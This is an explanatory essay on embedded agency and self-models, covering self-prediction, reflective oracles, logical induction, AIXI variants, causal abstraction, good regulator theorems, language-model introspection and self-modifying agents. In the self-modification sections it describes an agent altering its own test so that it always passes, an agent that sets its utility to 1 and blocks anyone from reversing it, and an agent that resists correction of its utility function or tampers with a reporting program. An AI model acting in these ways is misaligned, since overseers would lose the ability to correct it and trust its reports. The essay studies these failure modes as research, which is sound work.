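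The agent could instead try each action occasionally, at times it can't predict. For example, it can follow a rule to take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This makes the assistant's contrary behaviour a safeguard, since the agent keeps itself from predicting its choice so that it can learn what its options lead to.

But an occasional experiment can have different consequences from a regular policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. An interviewer who can read its code might overlook a small chance of a random theft, but would not hire an agent whose policy is to steal. The agent could therefore learn from its experiments that stealing is beneficial.

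People rarely have this difficulty. Someone about to take the ten might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five" and still choose correctly. Demski and Garrabrant don't think anyone yet understands how people do this. A self-model that correctly predicts one action isn't enough to make a choice. The agent also needs reasonable predictions about what would happen if it took the other actions, which is a form of completeness under intervention.

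### Reflective oracles and logical induction

An agent can avoid the contradictions by predicting probabilities instead of definite actions. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who could predict each other's moves exactly would face the same paradox as the assistant, because each would change their move in response. The game-theoretic solution is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Each can then know the other's strategy without knowing the next move.

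Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, extend this idea to programs. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Normally an oracle cannot answer every question about programs that use it, because such a program could query the oracle about what the program itself will output and then output something else. A reflective oracle can answer these questions because it randomises its answer wherever a definite one would lead to a contradiction.

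The oracle takes a program and a probability and answers whether the program will produce a certain output with more than that probability. It must answer correctly unless the true probability exactly equals the given one, in which case it may answer at random.

Suppose the contrary assistant asks the oracle whether it will delete the file with probability greater than one half. If the oracle answers yes, the assistant asks first, and if it answers no, the assistant deletes. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the assistant deletes with probability $1-q$:

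- If $1-q$ were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then $q$ would be 1 and the assistant would never delete.
- If $1-q$ were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then $q$ would be 0 and the assistant would always delete.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so $q$ must be exactly one half. The assistant can now know the correct probability of its own action, but not which action it will take.

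No real computer could implement reflective oracles. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents based on them need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

An ideal Bayesian agent is certain of everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so if it knows its own code, it also knows its own action. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, does not assume this certainty. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or disproved them, including statements about what its own program will output, and revises those probabilities as it computes more.

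This requires a new standard for good probabilities. Traditionally, nobody should be able to offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. No realistic agent can meet this standard for logical statements, because someone who has worked out more consequences can always exploit it. Logical induction therefore considers only bets that someone could find with limited computation.

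A logical inductor can also handle a statement such as "the probability I now assign to this statement is less than one half". Assigning a probability clearly below one half would make the statement true, and assigning one clearly above would make it false. Over a series of such statements, its probabilities approach one half.

An ordinary computer could run a logical inductor, unlike a reflective oracle, but far too slowly to be practical. Its guarantees are about the long run, so the agent may not have a good estimate before a particular decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe the logical inductor as an early attempt.

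### Putting AIXI inside its world

AIXI, the ideal learner that stands outside its environment, does not have to predict itself. The most direct way to embed it in its environment is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis, so they did one.

The resulting agent is called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI has hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and treats the actions as given. Joint AIXI instead has hypotheses about the entire sequence of actions and observations. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it predicted the agent's past actions well, even though the agent chose those actions itself.

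Wyeth and Hutter analyzed joint AIXI in a simple world where, at each step, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it has received falls toward zero. Ordinary AIXI always assigns them a probability above a fixed positive number, whatever actions it takes.

The sequences that cause the failure are not computable, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so there is no obvious guarantee that it can learn to predict them. But a deployed agent would choose its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence. Whether joint AIXI would behave badly in practice is an open question.

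A partial repair is to rescale the probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less because its hypotheses allow for the interaction to end. With rescaling, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic, computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with random elements, but they haven't ruled it out.

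They favour another design, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it no longer has any reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's.

Self-AIXI also tries to learn its own policy. It looks only one step ahead and chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The theory requires an optimal policy to be among those the agent considers possible for itself. Wyeth and Hutter state that reflective oracles make this easy to arrange. For the proof, they cite *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, a follow-up paper with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor that was under review in 2025.

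"Limit-computable" means that a program can produce estimates that converge on the right answer, although it may never be able to tell how close it is. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. We could therefore stop an approximation of reflective AIXI at any time and use its current answer, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a better result than any proved for the original AIXI. But the exact agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that tries to improve itself to make up for limited computing power.

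## What can a smaller self-model safely leave out?

An agent with limited memory and computing time has to use a self-model that is simpler than the agent. A simpler model can omit detail and still be exact. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who knows a program's instructions and can work out its output without knowing how the hardware moves each bit. The difficulty is knowing which details the model can leave out.

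### A test for simpler models

A causal model gives the result of changing a variable, as well as the values that the variable normally takes. To compare a detailed causal model of an agent with a simpler one, we need two translations. One of them, $\tau$, turns each detailed state into a simplified state. The other, $\omega$, turns each intervention on the agent into an intervention on the simpler model. There are then two ways to work out the simplified result of an intervention $i$:

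1. Intervene on the agent, then simplify the outcome.
2. Simplify the intervention, then carry it out in the simpler model.

The simpler model is adequate for a set of interventions if both ways give the same answer for every intervention in the set:

$$\tau(\text{outcome of } i \text{ in the agent}) = \text{outcome of } \omega(i) \text{ in the simpler model}$$

Geiger and colleagues call this an exact transformation. Their "constructive abstraction" also requires each variable in the simpler model to correspond to its own group of detailed variables. Any detailed variables left over are "forgotten".

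They show that every such simplification combines three operations. The office assistant's designers could drop a variable, such as the time of the last backup. They could merge several variables into one, such as by replacing a thousand notes with the number of notes that favour speed. Or they could merge values, by treating every wording of "ask before deleting a file" as the same rule. Each operation can go wrong. For example, counting the notes works only if they all have the same influence. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn against replacing variables with their sum when different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

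Whether a model passes the test depends on the set of interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters and two possible advertisements. The voters fall into three groups, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A simpler model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still give the correct effect of running either advertisement. But if someone changes the third voter's vote directly, it is unclear how the simpler model should change to match. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes this as a partial intervention on a simplified variable, which the set of allowed interventions has to exclude.

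In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a detailed model contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and a simpler one contains only its kinetic and potential energy. If we set all three variables at once, we can calculate both energies, and the simpler model works. If we change only the mass, the simpler model has no corresponding variable to change, so the intervention translates into doing nothing, even though both energies change. Beckers and Halpern keep the simpler model by ruling out changes to the mass alone.

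A short list of interventions makes the test easy to pass. Beckers and Halpern show that if only one situation ever occurs and nobody intervenes, two completely unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other. A declared self-model may therefore pass every check only because the checks involved few interventions.

### The instruction and the memory

Suppose we score how readily the assistant deletes files without asking. Its instruction setting $I$ is 0 if the text tells it to be careful and 1 if the text tells it to be quick. Its memory setting $M$ is 0 if its notes favour care and 1 if they favour speed. The score is

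$$A = 2 + 2I + 3M.$$

The notes record how the assistant has been working, and in this example it has been working as the text says. So the memory normally copies the instruction, and $M = I$. Anyone who watches the assistant sees a score of 2 with the careful text and 7 with the quick text. The simpler model

$$A = 2 + 5I$$

leaves out the memory and fits every observation.

Now the owner changes the text from quick back to careful. The assistant's saved notes stay the same, so $I = 0$ and $M = 1$. The simpler model predicts a score of 2, but the assistant scores $2 + 0 + 3 = 5$.

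| Situation | $I$ | $M$ | Assistant's score | Prediction of $2 + 5I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful text and notes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Quick text and notes | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Text set back to careful, notes kept | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Text and notes both set back | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Notes set back, quick text kept | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The numbers are invented, and the formula would not reproduce all of Tallam's scores.

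More observations of the undisturbed assistant would not reveal the mistake, because every formula $A = 2 + bI + cM$ with $b + c = 5$ fits them equally well. If only the text affected the score, setting it back would give a score of 2, and if only the notes did, it would give 7. The owner can find $b$ and $c$ with a single experiment. Setting back only the text gives a score of 5, so $c = 3$ and $b = 2$.

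A better formula for $I$ alone wouldn't help either, because a model without the memory represents "set back the text" and "set back the text and the notes" as the same intervention, $I = 0$. The assistant scores 5 after one and 2 after the other, so no model that contains only $I$ can predict both scores correctly.

However, leaving out the memory is harmless if every permitted intervention resets the text and the notes together. The assistant's score is then always 2 or 7, and the simpler model predicts both correctly. The designers could ensure this with a single reset button, without needing to know how much of the behaviour comes from the notes.

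Leaving the notes out of the self-model can also be harmless if they adjust quickly to changes in the text. If the assistant rewrote all its notes to match the text before its next action, changing the text to "careful" would soon give a score of 2, as the simpler model predicts. But the prediction could fail again if someone switched off the rewriting or edited the notes afterwards.

Beckers and Halpern suggest that the allowed interventions might be those on variables we control. But an embedded agent can also undergo changes that nobody permitted. For example, a disk fault could erase the assistant's notes, or another program could overwrite them, and the reset button would not prevent either. The self-model therefore has to be adequate for any change that could happen, unless something else prevents that change.

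We can also measure how far a model is from passing the test by its largest error. With the reset button, that error is zero. If the owner can also edit the text separately, it is 3, on a scale where undisturbed scores run only from 2 to 7. If the owner rarely edits the text, the average error could be small even though the model is wrong in the cases where its prediction matters.

### Does a capable agent need a model?

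The best-known result linking good performance to having a model is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that responds to a system in order to control the outcome, such as an airport control tower that directs aircraft. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's response and $Z$ the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how widely the outcomes vary.

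The proof is short:

1. Suppose that in some state $s$ an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome $z_2$.
2. It could shift some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all.
3. In each state, then, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome. It can pick one of them and always use it without affecting the entropy.

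The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives a fixed response to each state, so that $R = h(S)$ for some function $h$. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system in this sense. They accept that other optimal regulators may not be models in this sense, but call those unnecessarily complex. One example would be a thermostat that tosses a coin each time to choose between two identical heaters.

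Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original theorem paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. One objection is that the regulator in the proof can see the system's state perfectly, so it need not reconstruct anything. Another is that a "model" is any response that depends only on the state, so a device that copied its input straight to its output would qualify. The theorem shows that a simple optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state and then responded to it, but not that any such calculation takes place inside the regulator.

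Wentworth's repaired version adds a reason to store information. The regulator receives one batch of data, has to decide what to remember, and then receives a second batch before it acts. The second batch can determine what kind of decision it faces. For instance, someone might read a weather report in the morning and learn only in the afternoon whether they have to choose a coat, plan a harvest or place a bet on rain. He needs four conditions:

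- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
- It has to keep information from the first batch until it decides.
- It keeps as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The possible decisions are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one decision should come out differently.

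The regulator should act the same way after any two morning reports that imply the same probabilities, so it has no need to store the difference between them. If the reports imply different probabilities, it must store the difference, because some afternoon decision will depend on which report it received. The regulator must therefore store information equivalent to the probabilities, however it encodes them. This is much closer to what we usually mean by a model. Wentworth also shows that the original argument extends to a regulator with imperfect information, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends it further, to outcomes that are partly random.

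The objection about what counts as a model persists. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the original theorem and a related principle in control theory provide no evidence that agents need internal models, because the definition they use also covers systems that have none.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, respond to this kind of worry by treating the model as something an observer attributes to the agent. The observer chooses which joint states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the two never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives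 new information.

The model can be trivial. In a room that stays at a comfortable temperature on its own, an agent that does nothing is a good regulator, and the observer can attribute to it an unchanging belief that the temperature is comfortable. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why some simple robots and simulated creatures perform tasks without any apparent model.

### Agents that handle many goals or changes

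A stronger argument comes from Richens and colleagues (2025). In *General agents contain world models*, they consider agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, including goals that take many steps. They prove that an outsider can recover an approximate model of the environment from such an agent's choices. The model gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another.

The method gives the agent pairs of goals to choose between. Roughly, one goal is for an action to produce a certain outcome at most $r$ times in $n$ attempts, and the other is for it to do so more than $r$ times. An agent that is good at reaching its goals will choose the more likely one. The value of $r$ at which its choice changes therefore gives an estimate of the outcome's probability, which is more precise when $n$ is larger. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability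 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this finding to cases with incomplete observations and randomness.

The range of goals is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate rewards without learning these probabilities. An assistant that only has to choose the best next action may know little beyond which action that is.

An agent can have accurate probabilities without knowing what causes what. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt conclude that any agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture and training. Together, the two results imply that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

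The office assistant's knowledge of itself can have the same gap, because the formula $2 + 5I$ works for any goal until someone changes only the text.

### Does any of this imply a self-model?

These theorems concern models of the environment, and in most of them the agent is not part of that environment. The model that Richens and colleagues recover treats the agent's action as an input. It describes what will happen if the assistant deletes a file, but not what would lead the assistant to delete it.

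We could count the assistant's notes as part of its environment. If the assistant could then reach a wide range of goals about its notes, the theorem would imply that it contains a model of how they change. We could treat the instruction text the same way, but not the whole agent, because something has to make the choices. An outsider could extract this model by testing the assistant, but the assistant might not use it when considering a change to itself, and its declared self-model might not include it.

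The 2024 theorem is even harder to apply. It covers tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the other variables that determine its payoff. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella meets this condition because the decision doesn't affect the weather, but an agent's decision about whether to rewrite its own memory usually does alter some of those variables.

Virgo and colleagues include self-regulation in their definition, which covers an organism that keeps its own body temperature steady as well as a thermostat that controls a room. In both cases, the theorem yields a model of the environment. As far as this theorem goes, then, an agent can regulate itself well without having any model of itself.

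In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) derives a small piece of self-representation. Suppose an agent can do better by responding differently to events it caused and events it only observed, even when they look the same. Bennett proves that the agent's internal state must then record which kind of event occurred. For example, if a file has disappeared, an assistant may need to know whether it deleted the file itself to decide whether to warn the user. The premise comes close to stating the conclusion, since an agent cannot act on a distinction that makes no difference to its internal state. The record also covers only which events the agent caused, so an assistant could have it and still know nothing about how its notes affect its decisions.

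### When every available self-model is wrong

An agent that learns about itself usually starts with a set of candidate self-models and compares their predictions with what happens. Many guarantees about learning assume that one of the candidates is true, a condition called realizability. An embedded agent often can't meet this condition, because the true description may be too large to store. Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, the agent's confidence may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and of hidden variables may be poor, and it may misidentify causes.

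We can see the swings in confidence with a version of the assistant whose text always says to be careful. Its notes now vary at random, and on any given day they are equally likely to favour care or speed. Its score is therefore 2 on about half of all days and 5 on the rest. Suppose it considers two self-models, neither of which includes the memory:

- "I am careful", which gives a probability of $2/3$ to a score of 2 and $1/3$ to a score of 5.
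- "I am quick", which reverses these probabilities.

Every score of 2 doubles the odds in favour of "I am careful", and every score of 5 halves them. Once there have been ten more 2s than 5s, the odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. But the scores are as random as coin tosses, so the 5s will eventually catch up and lead by ten, and the assistant will then be just as sure that it is quick. It will never settle on one answer, however much data it gets, because both are wrong.

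Bayesian learning still gives a guarantee about predictions. Measured in bits, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any candidate $h$ by at most

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)},$$

where $\pi(h)$ is the probability it gave to $h$ at the start. With two equally likely candidates, this is one bit, however long the learning lasts. So the assistant will predict its scores almost as well as the better of its two self-models. But it may still predict them poorly, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after an intervention on the text or the notes.

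The missing memory at least produces unexplained variation in this case. When the notes copy the text perfectly, it produces none.

Most real cases would probably fall in between. Suppose the text is equally often careful and quick, and the notes match it 90% of the time. With the careful text, the average score is $2 + 3 \times 0.1 = 2.3$. With the quick text, it is $2 + 2 + 3 \times 0.9 = 6.7$. The best formula without the memory is then

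$$A = 2.3 + 4.4I,$$

which suggests that changing the text alters the score by 4.4. If the notes stay as they are, it actually alters the score by 2. Collecting more data would make the assistant more certain of the wrong number. The variation that remains would look like noise, and an agent that expects some noise in its behaviour has no particular reason to look for a missing part.

A designer who had never heard of the notes could still learn from an experiment that the self-model was incomplete. They could change the text and see a score of 5 instead of 2, but they would need further experiments to find the missing part. They would also have to decide whether the error matters. Demski and Garrabrant note that models at different levels of detail often contradict each other, and that a contradiction may be acceptable in an approximation or may mean that one of the models needs revising.

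### What language models report about themselves

Researchers can compare a language model's account of itself with its internal workings, because they can measure and change its internal values directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method gives the right answer for any sum, but an engineer who relied on the model's account to correct a mistake would look for a carrying step that the researchers did not find. Their tracing used a simplified stand-in for the network, so it may have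 missed part of the computation.

Later in 2025, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether models notice a change to their internal state. Lindsey added the pattern of activity associated with a concept, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami, Jain and Sinha obtained the same rate with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they reworded the question or offered a choice of answers. It could still classify the strength of the injection into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied a model with 32 billion parameters that almost always denied the injections,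 although its internal activity showed signs of detecting them. Giving it accurate information about how introspection might work in such models raised its detection rate from under 1% to nearly 40%, with few additional false alarms. A model's reports about itself can therefore depend heavily on the prompt. All three experiments also tested whether a model can detect a single added concept, which is much easier than working out which internal parts produce a given behaviour.

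## What happens when an agent changes the parts it describes?

A self-model can be correct when someone writes it and wrong a day later, because the agent can change the parts it describes. Take the formula for how readily the office assistant deletes files without asking,

$$A = 2 + 2I + 3M,$$

where $I$ is the setting of the instruction text and $M$ the setting of the notes. Suppose this formula is the assistant's self-model, and it correctly predicts the effect of changing either setting. One night the assistant replaces its policy with a version that relies more on the notes, and the true formula becomes $A = 2 + I + 4M$. While the notes match the text, the score is still 2 with the careful text and 7 with the quick text, so nobody who watches the assistant will see a difference. But if the owner changes only the text from quick to careful, the score falls to 6, while the self-model predicts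 5. The self-model has gone out of date.

A regular test could catch this. Each night, the assistant could change the text, leave the notes alone, measure the score and compare it with the prediction. But the test is also part of the assistant, and the new version may alter it. If the new version gives the test the predicted score instead of the measured one, the test will pass every night. The owner could correct an out-of-date self-model, but the altered test would no longer show that it is out of date.

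### An agent that picks its next policy

Whether an agent would choose a harmful change depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this with a model in which every action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, p_{t+1}).$$

The first part, $\check{a}_t$, is an ordinary action in the world, such as deleting a file. The second part, $p_{t+1}$, names the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that names its current policy at every step never modifies itself.

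The agent picks a name because it cannot have every policy available as an option. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, so there are always more policies than the actions could include, and some policies must go without a name. The names could be computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into a policy.

In another version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead. This changes its behaviour indirectly, because later versions of the agent will pursue whatever the new function rewards.

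Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy depends on the whole history, so an agent can behave differently as it gains experience while its policy stays the same. Saving a note would therefore leave the office assistant's policy unchanged, although it counts as self-modification under the broader definition that includes memory. Accidents can also count as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes how it acts from then on.

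### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to value the future. The three differ in which utility function the agent uses to evaluate later events and which policy it expects to follow then.

A hedonistic agent judges each future event by the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy would remain in charge. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that its next policy will choose its next action. With $u_t$ for the current utility function, $\gamma$ for the discount factor (how much a step counts compared with the one before) and $V_t$ for later value as judged by $u_t$, the realistic value of an action is

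$$Q_t(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right].$$

The ignorant value uses the present policy in place of the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$. The hedonistic value uses the next utility function in place of $u_t$, and does the same at every later step.

Suppose the office assistant's work has a utility of 0.8 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the assistant keeps its current utility function, the total value is $0.8 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 8$. It could instead adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. It would then have no reason to prefer one action to another, so suppose its work would have a utility of only 0.2 per step by the original function.

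| Agent | Judges the future by | Value of carrying on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | its current utility function | 8 | 2.6 |

The hedonistic assistant makes the change, since a constant utility of 1 gives the largest possible total. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, even one that correctly predicts what its future policy will do. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it use a command to set its utility to 1 permanently. It then no longer needs to play well and only has to stop anyone from changing the utility function back.

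The ignorant assistant is indifferent to the change because it expects its current policy to do the work either way. It may therefore make the change by accident, or damage itself in some other way. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still value its actions as an ignorant agent does. An accurate self-model therefore doesn't protect an agent that ignores it when comparing actions.

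The realistic assistant refuses the change. It predicts that the new version will do poor work, and it uses its current utility function to value the change at 0.8 for this step plus $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ for all later steps.

### What the safety result assumes

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The argument goes one step at a time:

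1. Suppose the agent picks a next policy that would act worse than the original one after some possible observation.
2. That observation has a positive probability, so the choice lowers the agent's expected utility.
3. The agent could have kept a policy without this flaw, so its choice was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

The agent may still modify itself, for instance to run faster without changing its behavior. The designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification, which would be hard to write without also forbidding useful changes.

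The result depends on several assumptions:

- The starting policy is exactly optimal.
- The agent knows what each modification will do.
- The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the environment depend only on ordinary actions and observations, and ignore the modifications themselves.
- Nobody else modifies the agent.

The most demanding of these assumptions for a self-model is that the agent knows the effects of its modifications. This amounts to assuming that its self-model is complete enough to predict them all, and Everitt and colleagues call removing the assumption an important next step. In practice, the office assistant might install a new policy without knowing that the policy relies more heavily on the notes.

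The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A later policy might act badly after an action that the agent would never take. Everitt and colleagues observe that this shouldn't affect what the agent actually does. But it could matter if an operator overrides one of the agent's actions, because the agent may then be in a history that the guarantee doesn't cover.

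The result also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with things outside itself. The realistic chess player would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the program that reports the state of the board. If the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it, for the same reason that it won't change the function on its own.

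### Agents that make small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. They consider an agent whose choices cost it at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ of its total expected value, as judged at the start. If the agent can modify itself, the value it stands to lose from step $t$ onwards can be as large as

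$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is all the value there is to lose. The bound grows exponentially with $t$ because of discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so an agent can be almost optimal at the start and still accept a huge loss later.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. At each step it can take a useful action worth 1 or a useless one worth 0. Each policy switches the agent to the next in a series, and after a certain point all the policies choose the useless action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can do useful work for 44 steps and none after that. It loses just under 0.1 out of a possible 10 when judged from the start, but all 10 when judged from step 45.

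The deterioration matters little to someone who really values the future at the discounted rate, because the loss measured from the start never exceeds $\varepsilon$. But designers often discount the future because long-term planning takes too much computation, and they may care about step 45 as much as step 1. A smaller discount factor also makes the deterioration faster. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the possible loss doubles at every step.

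Other imperfections do not get worse with time. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the environment or the wrong discount factor:

| Imperfection | Largest possible loss of value | Grows over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | $\min(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma))$ | yes, exponentially |
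| Utility function wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | no |
| Probabilities of observations wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | no |
| Too much discounting | depends on the correct and incorrect discount factors | no |

These agents make no modification that they judge harmful based on their slightly mistaken knowledge, so their later versions are no worse than the original. But the loss can be large from the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the most an agent can earn is 100. It loses at most 2 from an error of 0.01 in its utility function, but for an error of 0.01 in its predictions the bound is 99.5, because mistakes about each step add up over a long future. The true worst case is at least half of that bound. An agent that cannot modify itself faces the same losses.

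An inaccurate model of the environment is therefore an imperfection that doesn't grow, but we can't conclude the same about an inaccurate self-model. The analysis assumes that an agent with a wrong model has the wrong probabilities for observations but still knows exactly which policy it is installing. Tětek and colleagues don't treat mistakes about the agent itself separately, but their exponential bound applies to any agent that starts within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, whatever the reason for its error. Suppose the assistant installs a successor that works well for 44 steps and then stops, but the assistant's self-model omits the stop. The assistant would consider the successor perfect, and its loss would follow the exponential pattern.

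The agent might do better if it knew its reasoning was imperfect, because it could then be more reluctant to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this open, but point out that the agent's reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

The paper's bounds describe the worst case, and the paper stresses that not every such agent will perform this badly. An agent whose mistakes were random and mostly small might deteriorate much more slowly. The paper's model also leaves out any way for operators to correct the agent.

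### An agent on the environment's tape

In both papers, the agent is separate from its environment and modifies itself through special actions. An embedded agent has no separate channel for modifying itself. Tětek and colleagues note that without a clear boundary between an agent and its environment, it may not be possible to define which actions count as self-modification.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. The first stage moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines the actual policy and may leave the proposal unchanged, damage it or replace it. An outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. The second stage removes this machine, so the environment also does the agent's computing.

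We can picture the result as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape in the same way as the others. The agent is only a string of bits on it, and $\pi_t$ stands for that string at step $t$. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right],$$

where $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment will turn the string's past states into $\pi_t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula contains no actions or observations, because both are just changes to the tape. The designers choose only the first string, up to a maximum length, and the environment determines everything after that.

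Orseau and Ring also describe an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and its utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Patterns moving in from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting block has to avoid them. The heart may also drift away from its original cells.

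Once the agent and the environment interact, the boundary between them may blur or disappear, so it may no longer be clear which cells the self-model should describe. This is a different problem from an out-of-date formula. The office assistant would face it if it kept some of its notes in a document that other programs also edit. The utility function determines which starting block is best, but the block need not contain any representation of that function, so someone who searched the agent for its goal might not find one.

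An embedded agent of this kind can at least predict that people will change it. For example, it might expect its programmers to install new sensors, a change that AIXI cannot predict even in principle. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its memory.

Orseau and Ring's framework avoids the paradoxes of self-prediction by leaving the agent to deal with them. It ranks all possible starting strings by their value but gives no method for finding the best one, which may or may not reason about itself. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the framework assumes nothing about what the agent observes and so offers no way to work out $\rho$, which describes the universe we live in. He concludes that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution. Orseau and Ring acknowledge how little we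 know about $\rho$. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) also places the agent inside the environment's state, and shows that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its own part of that state.

### Learning from past changes

Hibbard's own proposal is the learned self-model of *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. It works as follows:

1. For each past step, the agent calculates how much discounted utility followed.
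2. It adds these values to its history, as if it had observed them.
3. It looks for the program that best explains the extended history, with a preference for short programs.
4. It uses this program to predict the value that would follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Because the same program also describes the environment, the agent can learn from other agents it has watched improve. Hibbard uses chess programs to show how results can depend on computing power. Their playing strength depends fairly regularly on how many moves ahead they search, so one can estimate how well an improved program will play before building it.

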